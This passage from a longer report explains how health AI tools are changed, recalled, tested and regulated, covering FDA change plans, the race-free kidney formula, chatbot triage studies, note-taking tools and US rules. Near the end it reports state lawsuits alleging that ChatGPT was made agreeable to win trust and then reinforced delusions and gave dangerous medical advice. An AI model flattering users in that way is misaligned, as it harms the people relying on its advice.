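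Comparing each update with the original device is also important. If each version's sensitivity only had to be within 3 percentage points of the previous version's, five updates could lower it from 90% to 75%.

In another of the agency's scenarios, the retrained alarm turns out to predict instability before it begins. The developer would need new authorisation to advertise this ability, because the plan contained no method for testing it.

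The plan's main weakness is that the FDA approves the test in advance but does not review each result before release, so hospitals depend on the developer to carry out the test honestly. The FDA recommends that labels summarise the current version's performance and the data behind each change, which would help hospitals decide whether to repeat their own tests.

### Current status of the guidance

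FDA's guidance on change control plans for AI devices is final and was last updated in August 2025. Like other FDA guidance, it contains recommendations, but in 2022 Congress gave the agency legal power to authorise such plans. FDA's separate guidance on plans for all medical devices was still a draft in May 2026.

In January 2025 the FDA published broader draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life cycle. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is one of the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The priorities also include draft guidance on generative AI, on which FDA (2026) had already issued a discussion paper in August, asking for comments on topics that include monitoring after sale.

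Other countries may adopt similar plans. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* describes a document in which an international forum of device regulators sets out principles for regulators to consider.

### Recalls of AI devices

A recall is a developer's action to correct or remove a faulty product, and for software it may simply be an update. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found that 60 of 950 AI devices (6.3%) had been recalled by November 2024. Some devices were recalled more than once, making 182 recall events in total. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of these events.

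About 43% of the recalls came within a year of the device's clearance, roughly twice the share for all devices cleared by the same route. That route does not require developers to test a product prospectively on patients. At the end of the study, 108 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices, of which 43 had been recalled by August 2024.

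| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

These figures suggest that clinical testing prevents recalls. Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after finding that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation. But the gap was much smaller after Ren and colleagues adjusted for other differences. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, they estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, though both estimates were very uncertain.

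Hardware may explain part of the disagreement. Products that combined software with equipment made up 26% of the devices in the later study but 67% of those recalled, so some recalls may have had little to do with the AI. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this difference.

### Gaps in incident reports

Manufacturers, hospitals and clinicians send reports of harm and malfunctions to an FDA database called MAUDE. Ren and colleagues searched it, along with safety notices from 18 European countries. The most common problems with recalled devices were in how people used them, followed by software faults and unexpected outputs. For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, the team found no matching report or notice. Some reports may have been filed under a different product name, but the result suggests that incident reports are an unreliable warning system.

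*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* questions whether MAUDE captures the problems specific to AI. A MAUDE report usually describes one event, such as a broken part or an injured patient. If a model misses disease more often in women, each missed case may look like an ordinary diagnostic error, and nobody will report it. The pattern appears only when someone compares many patients. In its guidance on change control plans, the FDA therefore asks developers how they will track misdiagnoses that do not qualify as reportable incidents.

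### Race in the kidney function formula

The revision of a kidney formula is one of the clearest examples of correcting past decisions as well as future ones. The formula is an ordinary clinical equation, but researchers fitted it to patients' data much as they would fit a health AI system.

Laboratories estimate kidney function from the level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle, in the blood. A widely used formula from 2009 also took account of age and sex, and multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. Its developers had found that Black participants in their studies had higher creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured kidney function. A replacement without race followed in 2021. For men with creatinine above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, the two formulas are:

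- 2009: 141 × (creatinine/0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age, multiplied by 1.159 if the patient is Black
- 2021: 142 × (creatinine/0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.7, the 2009 formula gives an estimate of 18, or about 21 if he is Black. In the United States, patients who are not on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their estimate is 20 or lower. The Black patient would therefore have had to wait until his kidneys got worse, while a White patient with the same test result could start right away. The 2021 formula gives both men 19.

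A Black patient's estimate reached 20 only when the formula without the multiplier would have given 17.3 (20/1.159). If the estimate without the multiplier was falling by 2 points a year, he lost about 16 months of waiting time.

In September 2021, a task force of two US kidney organisations recommended the new formula. The national transplant network banned race-based estimates for its waiting list in July 2022. From January 2023, it also required transplant hospitals to look for Black patients whom the old formula had delayed and apply to restore their lost time. By March 2024, more than 14,300 people had regained an average of about two years of waiting time, according to network figures reported by the Associated Press. More than 2,800 of them had received a transplant.

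### A suicide-risk model for US veterans

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has used a model called REACH VET since 2017 to find patients at high risk of suicide. Each month it identifies the patients in the top 0.1% of predicted risk at each VA facility. Staff then review their care and contact them.

In 2024 the Fuller Project, a news organisation that covers women, reported that the model gave preference to White men. Being divorced or widowed raised a man's score, but no similar combination raised a woman's. The model also left out military sexual trauma and violence by a partner, both of which are linked to suicide among women who have served.

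Part of this preference reflects real differences in risk. The suicide rate is about twice as high among male veterans as among female veterans, and about twice as high among White veterans as among Black veterans, so an accurate model will select mostly White men when the programme has few places. Unlike the care-management score, REACH VET was also trained to predict the outcome the programme is meant to prevent.

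Leaving out sexual trauma is a clearer fault. Suppose one facility's cut-off for calling patients is a predicted risk of 1%, and a woman's true risk is 1.2%, partly because someone sexually assaulted her during her service. A model that lacks this information might estimate her risk at 0.6%, so nobody would call her.

In 2025 the VA introduced a revised model, REACH VET 2.0, which drops race and ethnicity and adds military sexual trauma and partner violence. The new inputs could help the model find women like the one in the example. Without race, the model treats veterans with otherwise identical records alike, but its predictions may be less accurate for some groups. A good test would be to run both versions on the same past records and compare how many later suicide attempts each would have predicted among women, men and each racial group.

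Even a better ranking might not save lives. A VA evaluation published in 2021 found that patients in the programme kept more appointments and had fewer recorded suicide attempts than comparable patients, but found no difference in suicide deaths.

### The case for and against race as an input

The main argument for including race is accuracy. The study that introduced the 2021 kidney formula compared estimates with direct measurements of kidney function. The table shows each formula's median error, in the same units as the threshold of 20.

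| Formula | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, without the multiplier | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Simply deleting the multiplier would have produced the largest error for Black patients. The new formula spreads the error across both groups, so it is less accurate than the old one for people who are not Black. An estimate that is too low can get a patient onto the transplant list sooner, but it can also lead a doctor to reduce a drug dose or reject a willing kidney donor. Coots and colleagues' example of lung cancer screening raises a similar concern.

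The argument against adjusting for race is that race is a crude social category. The same multiplier applied to a recent immigrant from Nigeria and an American with one Black grandparent, and whether it applied depended on what someone had written in the record. The multiplier also stood in for an unknown cause, which could be diet, muscle mass or something in the original sample. A developer who adjusts for race may have less reason to look for that cause.

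Better measurements can reduce the conflict. In the same study, formulas that added a second blood marker, cystatin C, were more accurate and had smaller differences between racial groups. Runquist's criteria for deciding when to keep race or ancestry in a model allow its use in some cases. Adjusting for race or ancestry is hardest to justify where a better test exists and the adjustment delays care for people who already have less access to care.

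### Redress after a tool is retired

Most revisions help only future patients. The transplant network could also help patients already affected because laboratories had kept their creatinine results, anyone could recalculate the estimate of kidney function, and the network could restore the waiting time these patients had lost. It made hospitals responsible for finding them, so patients did not have to discover the error and file a claim themselves.

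The remedy did nothing for patients who had died or whose doctors had never referred them for a transplant. It also moved other people down the list, since the number of donated kidneys stayed the same. This disadvantaged them, though their earlier position depended partly on an error that had held others back.

For many health AI systems, the lost benefit cannot be restored. A health system cannot give someone the nurse's help that the care-management score denied them five years ago. It could, however, run a corrected score on its current patients and contact those whom the old one had passed over. The VA could do the same for veterans whom only the revised model selects. A hospital that retires a tool could follow these steps:

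1. Tell staff when the tool will stop, why, and what they should use instead.
2. Keep the final model, its earlier versions and the scores it gave.
3. Run the replacement on past patients to find those whose decisions would have been different.
4. Restore places, payments or waiting time where possible, and offer a new assessment where it is not.
5. Tell affected patients what happened and how to challenge the result.

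The second step conflicts with privacy, which is better protected by deleting records once a tool is no longer in use. US rules require device manufacturers to keep their records for the expected life of the device, and for at least two years after its release. Two years may be too short, because twelve years passed before the 2021 formula replaced the 2009 one. A hospital could limit the privacy risk by restricting routine access to the old scores and setting a date to delete them.

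## General-purpose chatbots and note-taking tools

Hospitals and patients now also use large language models, which companies train on large amounts of text to answer almost any request. Unlike a hospital with its own risk score, people who rely on these models for health care usually cannot inspect them or control when they change.

By 2024, about one in six American adults consulted a chatbot for health information at least once a month, according to surveys that Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) cite in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Clinicians also use language models to write up consultations.

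### How a general-purpose model changes each stage

Suppose a parent in the asthma example types a child's symptoms into a chatbot instead of waiting for the nurse to call. The table compares the two tools.

| Stage | Asthma score | General-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Has one intended use and one label | Answers questions on any subject, so the user decides what it is for |
| Data | The hospital can ask which patients the records cover | Outsiders can seldom examine the training text |
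| Development | The developer fits the model to recorded attacks | The developer trains the model to write replies that people find helpful |
| Validation | Testers compare scores with attacks | Results depend on how the user words the question and how testers grade the reply |
| Deployment | A trained nurse sees the score | The parent reads the reply alone |
| Maintenance | The hospital decides when to update or retire the score | The company can change or withdraw the model at any time |

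These tools have no fixed use, so the earlier safeguards are hard to apply. A hospital cannot check whether a medical label means the same thing for every subgroup, because these tools have no such label. There is also no human review when the patient who asked for the advice is the only person who reads it.

### Models alone and models with patients

Bean and colleagues tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they would normally use at home. Most people in the last group used a search engine or went straight to a website such as the NHS's.

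The models did well when the researchers gave them the full scenarios, but less well in conversation with participants.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Alone, named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| In conversation, named a relevant condition | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

Participants did even worse. Whichever of the three models they used, at most 34.5% named a relevant condition and at most 44.2% chose the right level of care. People without a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of chatbot users named a relevant condition, about 47% of people without a chatbot would have done so.

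In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, participants began by giving only part of the relevant information. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which about a third were correct, and participants were poor at picking out the right ones. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

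Tests without real users would have missed these problems. Models sometimes scored above 80% on related medical exam questions even when fewer than 20% of their users succeeded. Simulated patients, played by another language model, chose the right care 57% of the time, and their results only weakly predicted those of real people.

The participants were imagining an illness, so they could not notice a new symptom or feel how bad the pain was. The models also date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but are unsure whether the people using them would benefit.

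### A chatbot that interviews the patient

A chatbot can ask patients about their symptoms, as a doctor does, rather than rely on them to know which ones matter. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SymptomAI* with 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app who had symptoms of their own. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of a chatbot based on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four gathered more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses.

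The researchers checked the lists against diagnoses that clinicians had given some participants. The four interviewing versions were on average 28% more accurate than the ordinary one. Versions that used standard medical questions included the right diagnosis among their top five in 78% of cases, compared with 72% for those that chose their own questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

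In 517 cases, the chatbot's lists were also more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations. This comparison somewhat favours the software, because the doctors could not ask their own questions or examine anyone. Google staff ran the study, and the diagnoses came from participants' own reports.

The result is good evidence that interviewing reduces the loss of information from patient to model. It does not show whether patients then make better decisions, because the researchers graded the chatbot's list instead of what each person concluded from it. A patient could still ignore the right diagnosis on a list of five, as many did in the Oxford study.

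### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Pye (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds* that OpenAI first released it to a small group of users outside the EU, Switzerland and the UK, and that Americans could connect their medical records.

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT Health 60 written cases. They presented each case in 16 ways, varying the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency. The table covers the cases with a single correct answer.

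| Correct advice | Answers | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 65% | Not possible |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | Not possible | 52% |

The 52% that news reports focused on comes from 33 wrong answers about only two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The asthma attack accounted for 28 of them. In one reply, the chatbot noted an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, but then reasoned that the patient could still speak in full sentences. It made no such errors in 128 answers about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. The study therefore found a serious weakness with illnesses that become dangerous as they progress, but the 52% does not apply to emergencies in general.

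The safeguard for suicidal patients was also erratic, so users cannot learn when to rely on it. A banner linking to a crisis line appeared in all 16 answers to one patient, but in none of the 16 answers after the researchers added normal test results to the same case.

### How the format of a test affects the result

The researchers who tested ChatGPT Health had told it to answer with a letter from A to D and not to ask questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran the same 60 cases through six newer general models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They did not have access to ChatGPT Health.

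With the original instructions, these models gave advice that was not urgent enough in 17% of answers to the four emergency cases. When the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might and let the models reply in sentences, the figure rose to 50%. But the replies behind that figure all told the patient to get care the same day, and the graders counted them as "within 24–48 hours" because the scale had no same-day option. In a separate experiment with a different asthma case, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 replies written in sentences, but never in the 25 attempts where it had to pick a letter.

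A single percentage from one format is therefore a poor measure of how safe a chatbot is. The asthma problem still matters, because a parent who reads "see a doctor today" may wait until the afternoon with a child who needs oxygen now. Many of the replies also told patients to go to hospital if a particular sign was present, and only a test with real conversations could measure whether people check for that sign.

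### Advice that changes with the version

Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, tested 22 of OpenAI's models on 45 real cases from an online forum, giving each model every case ten times. The most accurate model, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time, and newer models were not more accurate overall. The table compares two versions tested nine months apart, using figures calculated from the study's error counts.

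| Model | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high (April 2025) | 69% | 21% | 10% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning (January 2026) | 52% | 48% | 0.2% |

The newer model is less accurate but almost never tells a sick person to wait. That might be a sensible trade-off for one worried patient, but it could crowd clinics with people who would have recovered at home. Under a change control plan, a device developer would have to justify such a change in advance, whereas a hospital that had built a service on the older model would have to discover it on its own.

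These results seem to contradict the ChatGPT Health study, where the worst errors were in the opposite direction. The mix of cases explains much of the difference, since only two of the 45 forum cases were emergencies.

The severity of errors matters as well as their number. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), doctors judged replies to 222 primary care questions. They rated 5% of Claude's replies unsafe, compared with 13% for GPT-4o and Llama 3. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review of tools built to sort patients by urgency, found that the tools underestimated urgency in 2% to 17% of assessments. None of the studies it reviewed reported serious harm caused by the tools. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, but researchers can measure a tool more consistently when it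 has a fixed use.

### Advice that changes with the patient's identity

A chatbot's answers may also depend on who the patient is. In a study published in 2025, Mahmud Omar's team gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, repeating each case with 32 descriptions of the patient while keeping the medical details the same. The models produced more than 1.7 million answers, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*

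The models recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as having a high income, and recommended no further tests more often for those described as having a low income. They recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. TechTarget reported that for some LGBTQIA+ groups, the models suggested mental health assessments six to seven times as often as doctors considered necessary.

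Omar, Soffer and colleagues' *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (2024), a smaller, earlier version of the study, names several of the models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2 72B and Gemma 2 9B. The size of the effect varied greatly by question. GPT-4o was 73% more likely to recommend a mental health assessment for a homeless patient than for one with no description. When a single model's urgency scores differed significantly, the gap was only about 3%.

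Not every difference is a bias, since a doctor might reasonably admit a homeless patient who has nowhere to recover. But income does not change whether a headache needs a scan, so differences in scans by income are much harder to defend. The cases were artificial, and the models had to choose from fixed options, a restriction that can affect results, as it did in the triage tests.

Instructing a model to avoid bias helps only partly. Such instructions reduced bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases, according to UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*. Later models may still be biased. Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, also found that descriptions of the patient influenced advice.

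Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of patients' race or sex on ChatGPT Health's responses, but their results were compatible with anything from 8 percentage points fewer dangerous errors for Black patients to 14 points more. The researchers did not vary income, housing or sexuality. Patients can leave such details out of a question, but a chatbot connected to their medical records may already have them.

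### Tools that write the clinician's notes

Note-taking tools, often called ambient scribes, record a consultation, turn the speech into text and use a language model to draft the note. The clinician is supposed to correct the draft before signing it. The clinician is better placed than a patient to do this review, because the clinician was in the room.

Randomised trials have found modest benefits. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-month trial in which 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, were assigned to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival called Nabla, or their usual methods. Time spent on each note fell by 9.5% more with Nabla than with usual methods. The change with DAX Copilot, 1.7%, was not statistically significant. Doctors reported that the drafts occasionally contained clinically significant errors. Afshar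 and colleagues (2025) studied 66 clinicians in Wisconsin in another trial and found a larger saving of about 30 minutes of documentation a day, along with some reduction in burnout.

Results look more impressive in studies without a comparison group. In one such study at six US health systems, the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 52% to 39% after 30 days, but people who volunteer to try a new tool may expect it to help.

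Note-taking tools can invent text as well as mishear words. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) found in *Careless Whisper* that OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper made up phrases or sentences in about 1% of audio samples, and that 38% of these inventions were potentially harmful. Many of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder, and their longer pauses seemed to make inventions more likely. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that Nabla had built its tool on Whisper and deleted the original recordings for data safety. Deleting them protects privacy but removes the only way to check a disputed note. A hospital could keep recordings for a short, stated period, long enough for the clinician and patient to review the note.

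Mistakes can spread beyond the consultation. If a draft note omits a child's steroid prescription and nobody notices, an asthma score calculated from the record will underestimate the child's risk.

In November 2025 a patient sued Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego health system, alleging that a clinician had recorded his appointment with Abridge's note-taking tool without telling him. He says his notes falsely stated that he had agreed. California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to its recording. If the allegation is true, the software or a template recorded consent that he never gave, so a line in the notes cannot be the only proof of consent. Staff could ask before each recording and offer to write the notes by hand if the patient refuses.

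### How WHO divides responsibility

WHO's 2024 guidance on large multi-modal models assigns duties to three parties. The developer builds the general model, the provider adapts it or builds it into a product, and the deployer offers that product to users. One organisation can have more than one role. The table applies these roles to a made-up hospital chatbot that advises parents about asthma.

| Role | Who | What it can control |
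|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that trained the model | Training data, general safety tests, notice of updates |
| Provider | A start-up that builds the chatbot | Instructions to the model, medical tests, emergency warnings |
| Deployer | The hospital | Where parents see it, local tests, a nurse to contact |

Suppose the chatbot tells the parent of a child in danger to wait until tomorrow. If the model often makes mistakes about asthma and its developer concealed this, the developer bears much of the responsibility. The provider is more to blame if it never tested the chatbot on emergencies, and the hospital if it ignored complaints from parents. Often several of these will be true, and the family cannot tell which. WHO therefore wants liability rules that cover the whole chain and let injured people obtain compensation without having to work out who was at fault. It also asks governments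 to require independent audits of widely used models after release, with published results for different groups of users.

The division of duties works only if each party passes on what it knows. Ko (2026) proposes controls for generative tools in hospitals, including limits on what they are used for, sources that staff can trace, a record of the model version, and restrictions on writing to the patient's record without a human check. A provider can often keep one version for a while, but must switch when the developer withdraws it.

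OpenAI has all three roles with ChatGPT Health. This makes it easier to identify who should be held responsible for bad advice, but no hospital can run local tests or overrule the chatbot. A disclaimer that the product is not for diagnosis or treatment does little to make up for this, since people consult it about urgent symptoms anyway. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest requiring safety tests before release, as for medical devices, and Bean and colleagues want those tests to include real users.

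### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the state alleged that the company had marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and caused other harms. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts.

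*Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying its hurting kids* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reported that the states rely on consumer protection laws. They argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it would keep adding safeguards with experts' help. It also said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In August it had introduced a teen version with stricter limits and parental controls. These measures address the claims about children more directly than the claims about medical advice, which also concern adults.

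The studies of chatbots give the states limited support. They show that some models gave unsafe answers to written questions, but not that OpenAI misled its customers or that a particular answer injured someone. A patient who sued over bad advice would have to show what the chatbot wrote, that he acted on it, and that earlier treatment would have helped. He might have saved the conversation, but he would need OpenAI's records to learn which version of the model answered him and whether the company already knew about the fault.

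## Legal duties in the United States and the European Union

The United States and the European Union have both tried to turn ethical principles for health AI into law. From January 2025, a US rule made developers of health-record software disclose facts about their predictive tools, but the repeal of that requirement takes effect on 28 December 2026. The EU's AI Act regulates how developers build AI systems and how hospitals use them. Its main duties for health AI will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, later than lawmakers first planned.

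### The 31 source attributes

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), runs a certification programme for health-record software. Participation is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes. In 2021, 96% of hospitals and 78% of doctors had certified software, according to survey data ONC published in the Federal Register, the US government's journal of rules and proposals.

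ONC's 2024 rule covered tools that learn from training data and produce a prediction, recommendation or similar output. Developers had to give users 31 source attributes for each such tool they supplied with certified software. The table sorts the attributes by life cycle stage.

| Stage | Number | Source attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 10 | Developer's name and contact details; source of funding; what the tool's output means; type of output; intended use; intended patients; intended users; intended role in decisions; situations where users should not apply it; known risks and limits |
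| Data | 4 | Rules for including or excluding records; use of characteristics such as race, sex, age or language as inputs; how well the data represent these groups; relevance of the data to the setting where hospitals will use the tool |
| Development | 2 | Approach to making the output fair; methods for reducing bias |
| Validation | 9 | Where external validation took place; who did it; whom the external data represent; how the testers worked; accuracy and fairness on the developer's own test data; accuracy and fairness on external data; studies of the effect on patients |
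| Deployment | 2 | Accuracy on local patients; fairness on local patients |
| Maintenance | 4 | How and how often the developer monitors accuracy; the same for fairness; how and how often it updates the tool; how often it corrects problems |

The rule set no minimum standard of performance. A developer whose tool had never been tested on outside data could mark that information as unavailable. The attributes could still have helped a buyer. If they showed that only 5% of the children in an asthma score's training data had public insurance, a hospital where half the children have it would have good reason to run a silent trial before using the score.

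Developers also had to analyse eight characteristics of the tools they supplied, including validity, fairness, safety and privacy. They had to take steps to reduce the risks they found and publish a summary of their risk management practices.

Developers of certified software had narrower duties for tools from other companies. Their software had to let users record source attributes for those tools, but the developers did not have to obtain the information. A hospital that bought a care-management score separately might still not have learned that the score predicted cost.

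### Why ONC repealed the requirements

ONC published the repeal on 28 October 2026. According to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), most of the new rule takes effect on 28 December and a few parts on 1 January 2027. The rule also changes many requirements unrelated to AI. Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026) reports that the rule removes 14 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revises seven.

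When ONC proposed the repeal in December 2025, it wrote in the Federal Register that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute. Hospitals seldom publish how they choose software, so some may have used the attributes without leaving public evidence. Developers had told the agency that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the attributes. This is plausible, since a nurse answering a sepsis alert will not stop to read about the model's training data.

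ONC had also expected disclosure to lead hospitals to choose better tools. In 2024 it estimated that better sepsis prediction alone could save up to $3 billion over ten years. By the time of the proposal, it had found no research showing that the attributes had improved hospitals' choices. However, developers had first released software with the attributes less than a year earlier, which left little time for hospitals to replace a tool and for researchers to measure the results.

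Cost was another reason. Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) reports that HHS estimates the whole rule will save $1.55 billion. This is the present value of saving $108.1 million a year forever, discounted at 7% (108.1 / 0.07 ≈ 1,544 million). The estimate covers every requirement that the rule removes or revises, so it doesn't show how much the AI provisions cost. The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), argues that lower costs will bring in more competitors and give hospitals more choice.

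Developers also complained that the duties applied to them but not to other technology companies selling similar tools. ONC agreed and noted the limits of its legal powers. The rule was uneven, but Congress could also have fixed that by extending the duties to those companies. The repeal fits a change in federal policy too, as President Trump had revoked two executive orders that ONC cited when it adopted the rule.

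### Who the attributes were for

Most commenters on the proposal opposed removing the attributes, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the final rule. Some argued that the main readers were a hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams rather than bedside clinicians. These teams could check a tool before buying it and later compare its performance with the developer's disclosures.

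This is a strong reply to the point about busy clinicians but a weaker one to the lack of evidence, because ONC's statement also covered administrators. The agency could have surveyed hospital committees before deciding. If few had used the attributes, it could have asked whether the information was unhelpful or whether hospitals lacked people who could interpret it.

ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but, as Nonalgorithmic reports, also justified the repeal by arguing that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Both remain, but they cover different things from the source attributes.

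Hospitals can still use their contracts to request the 31 attributes, and revised information after each update. A large health system may be able to insist on this, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and may have nobody who knows what to ask.

### Section 1557 and discrimination by decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The ban covers most hospitals and many insurers. Section 92.210 of a 2024 HHS rule applies it to "patient care decision support tools".

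The provision covers more than AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, it covers paper flowcharts for triage and tools that assess a patient's health, eligibility for care or medical necessity. It applies only to tools that support clinical decisions affecting patients' care.

A hospital or insurer has three duties under the provision:

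1. It must not discriminate through its use of these tools.
2. It must make reasonable efforts to find tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
3. It must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool it finds.

The duty to look for tools depends on their inputs. It covers the old kidney formula because that formula multiplied the result for Black patients. A chest X-ray model that receives only an image might fall outside the duty, although such models can recognise race and may miss disease more often in some groups. The general ban would still apply to the X-ray model, but a hospital might not discover the problem until someone compared the model's errors across groups.

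Section 1557 places these duties on the hospital or insurer, which often cannot examine how the tool works. One of the 31 source attributes stated whether a tool used characteristics such as race, sex or age. HHS also said in 2024 that it would judge whether a hospital's efforts were reasonable partly by what the developer had told the hospital about the tool. ONC partly justified the repeal by citing the nondiscrimination rule, but the repeal removes information that helps hospitals comply with that rule.

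In October 2025 a federal court vacated parts of the 2024 rule in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*. HHS (2026) described those parts as concerning gender identity and announced that core protections remained in effect. In a formal notice published on 2 June, HHS (2026) confirmed that the other provisions are still in force.

### Which software the FDA regulates

Congress decided in 2016 that some decision-support software is not a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the exemption has four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

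1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or similar patterns.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely mainly on the software.

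The FDA revised its interpretation of these criteria on 6 January 2026. It had treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency will no longer enforce device rules against such software where only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Critics of the older guidance, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, had argued that its conditions went beyond the law and discouraged useful products.

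The table applies the criteria to several kinds of software. The two rows on heart disease follow examples from the guidance that the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory summarises in *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*.

| Software | Important feature | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray or retinal screening system | Analyses medical images | Device |
| Heart disease score based on weight, smoking, blood pressure and laboratory results | Estimates future risk from established data | Can be exempt |
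| The same score with unvalidated inputs, or one that predicts an imminent event | Goes beyond established long-term risk | Device |
| Symptom checker for patients | The user is not a health professional | Cannot use this exemption |
| Insurer's estimate of a nursing stay | Supports payment instead of diagnosis or treatment | Usually outside device rules |

Sepsis alerts are close to the boundary between device and non-device software. The National Law Review notes that the new guidance no longer lists "time-critical decision making" as a feature that makes software a device under the third criterion. But a sepsis alert may still count as predicting an imminent event. Hundreds of hospitals used Epic's first sepsis model without FDA clearance, while Bayesian Health obtained clearance for its rival product.

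The fourth criterion, which Hooper Lundy quotes in full, makes a clinician's judgement the main safeguard for exempt software. This may be reasonable for a short points score, where a nurse can check every item. The safeguard seems less reliable for complex models, because doctors in the experiment with biased pneumonia ratings still followed many of the wrong ratings when they saw heat maps.

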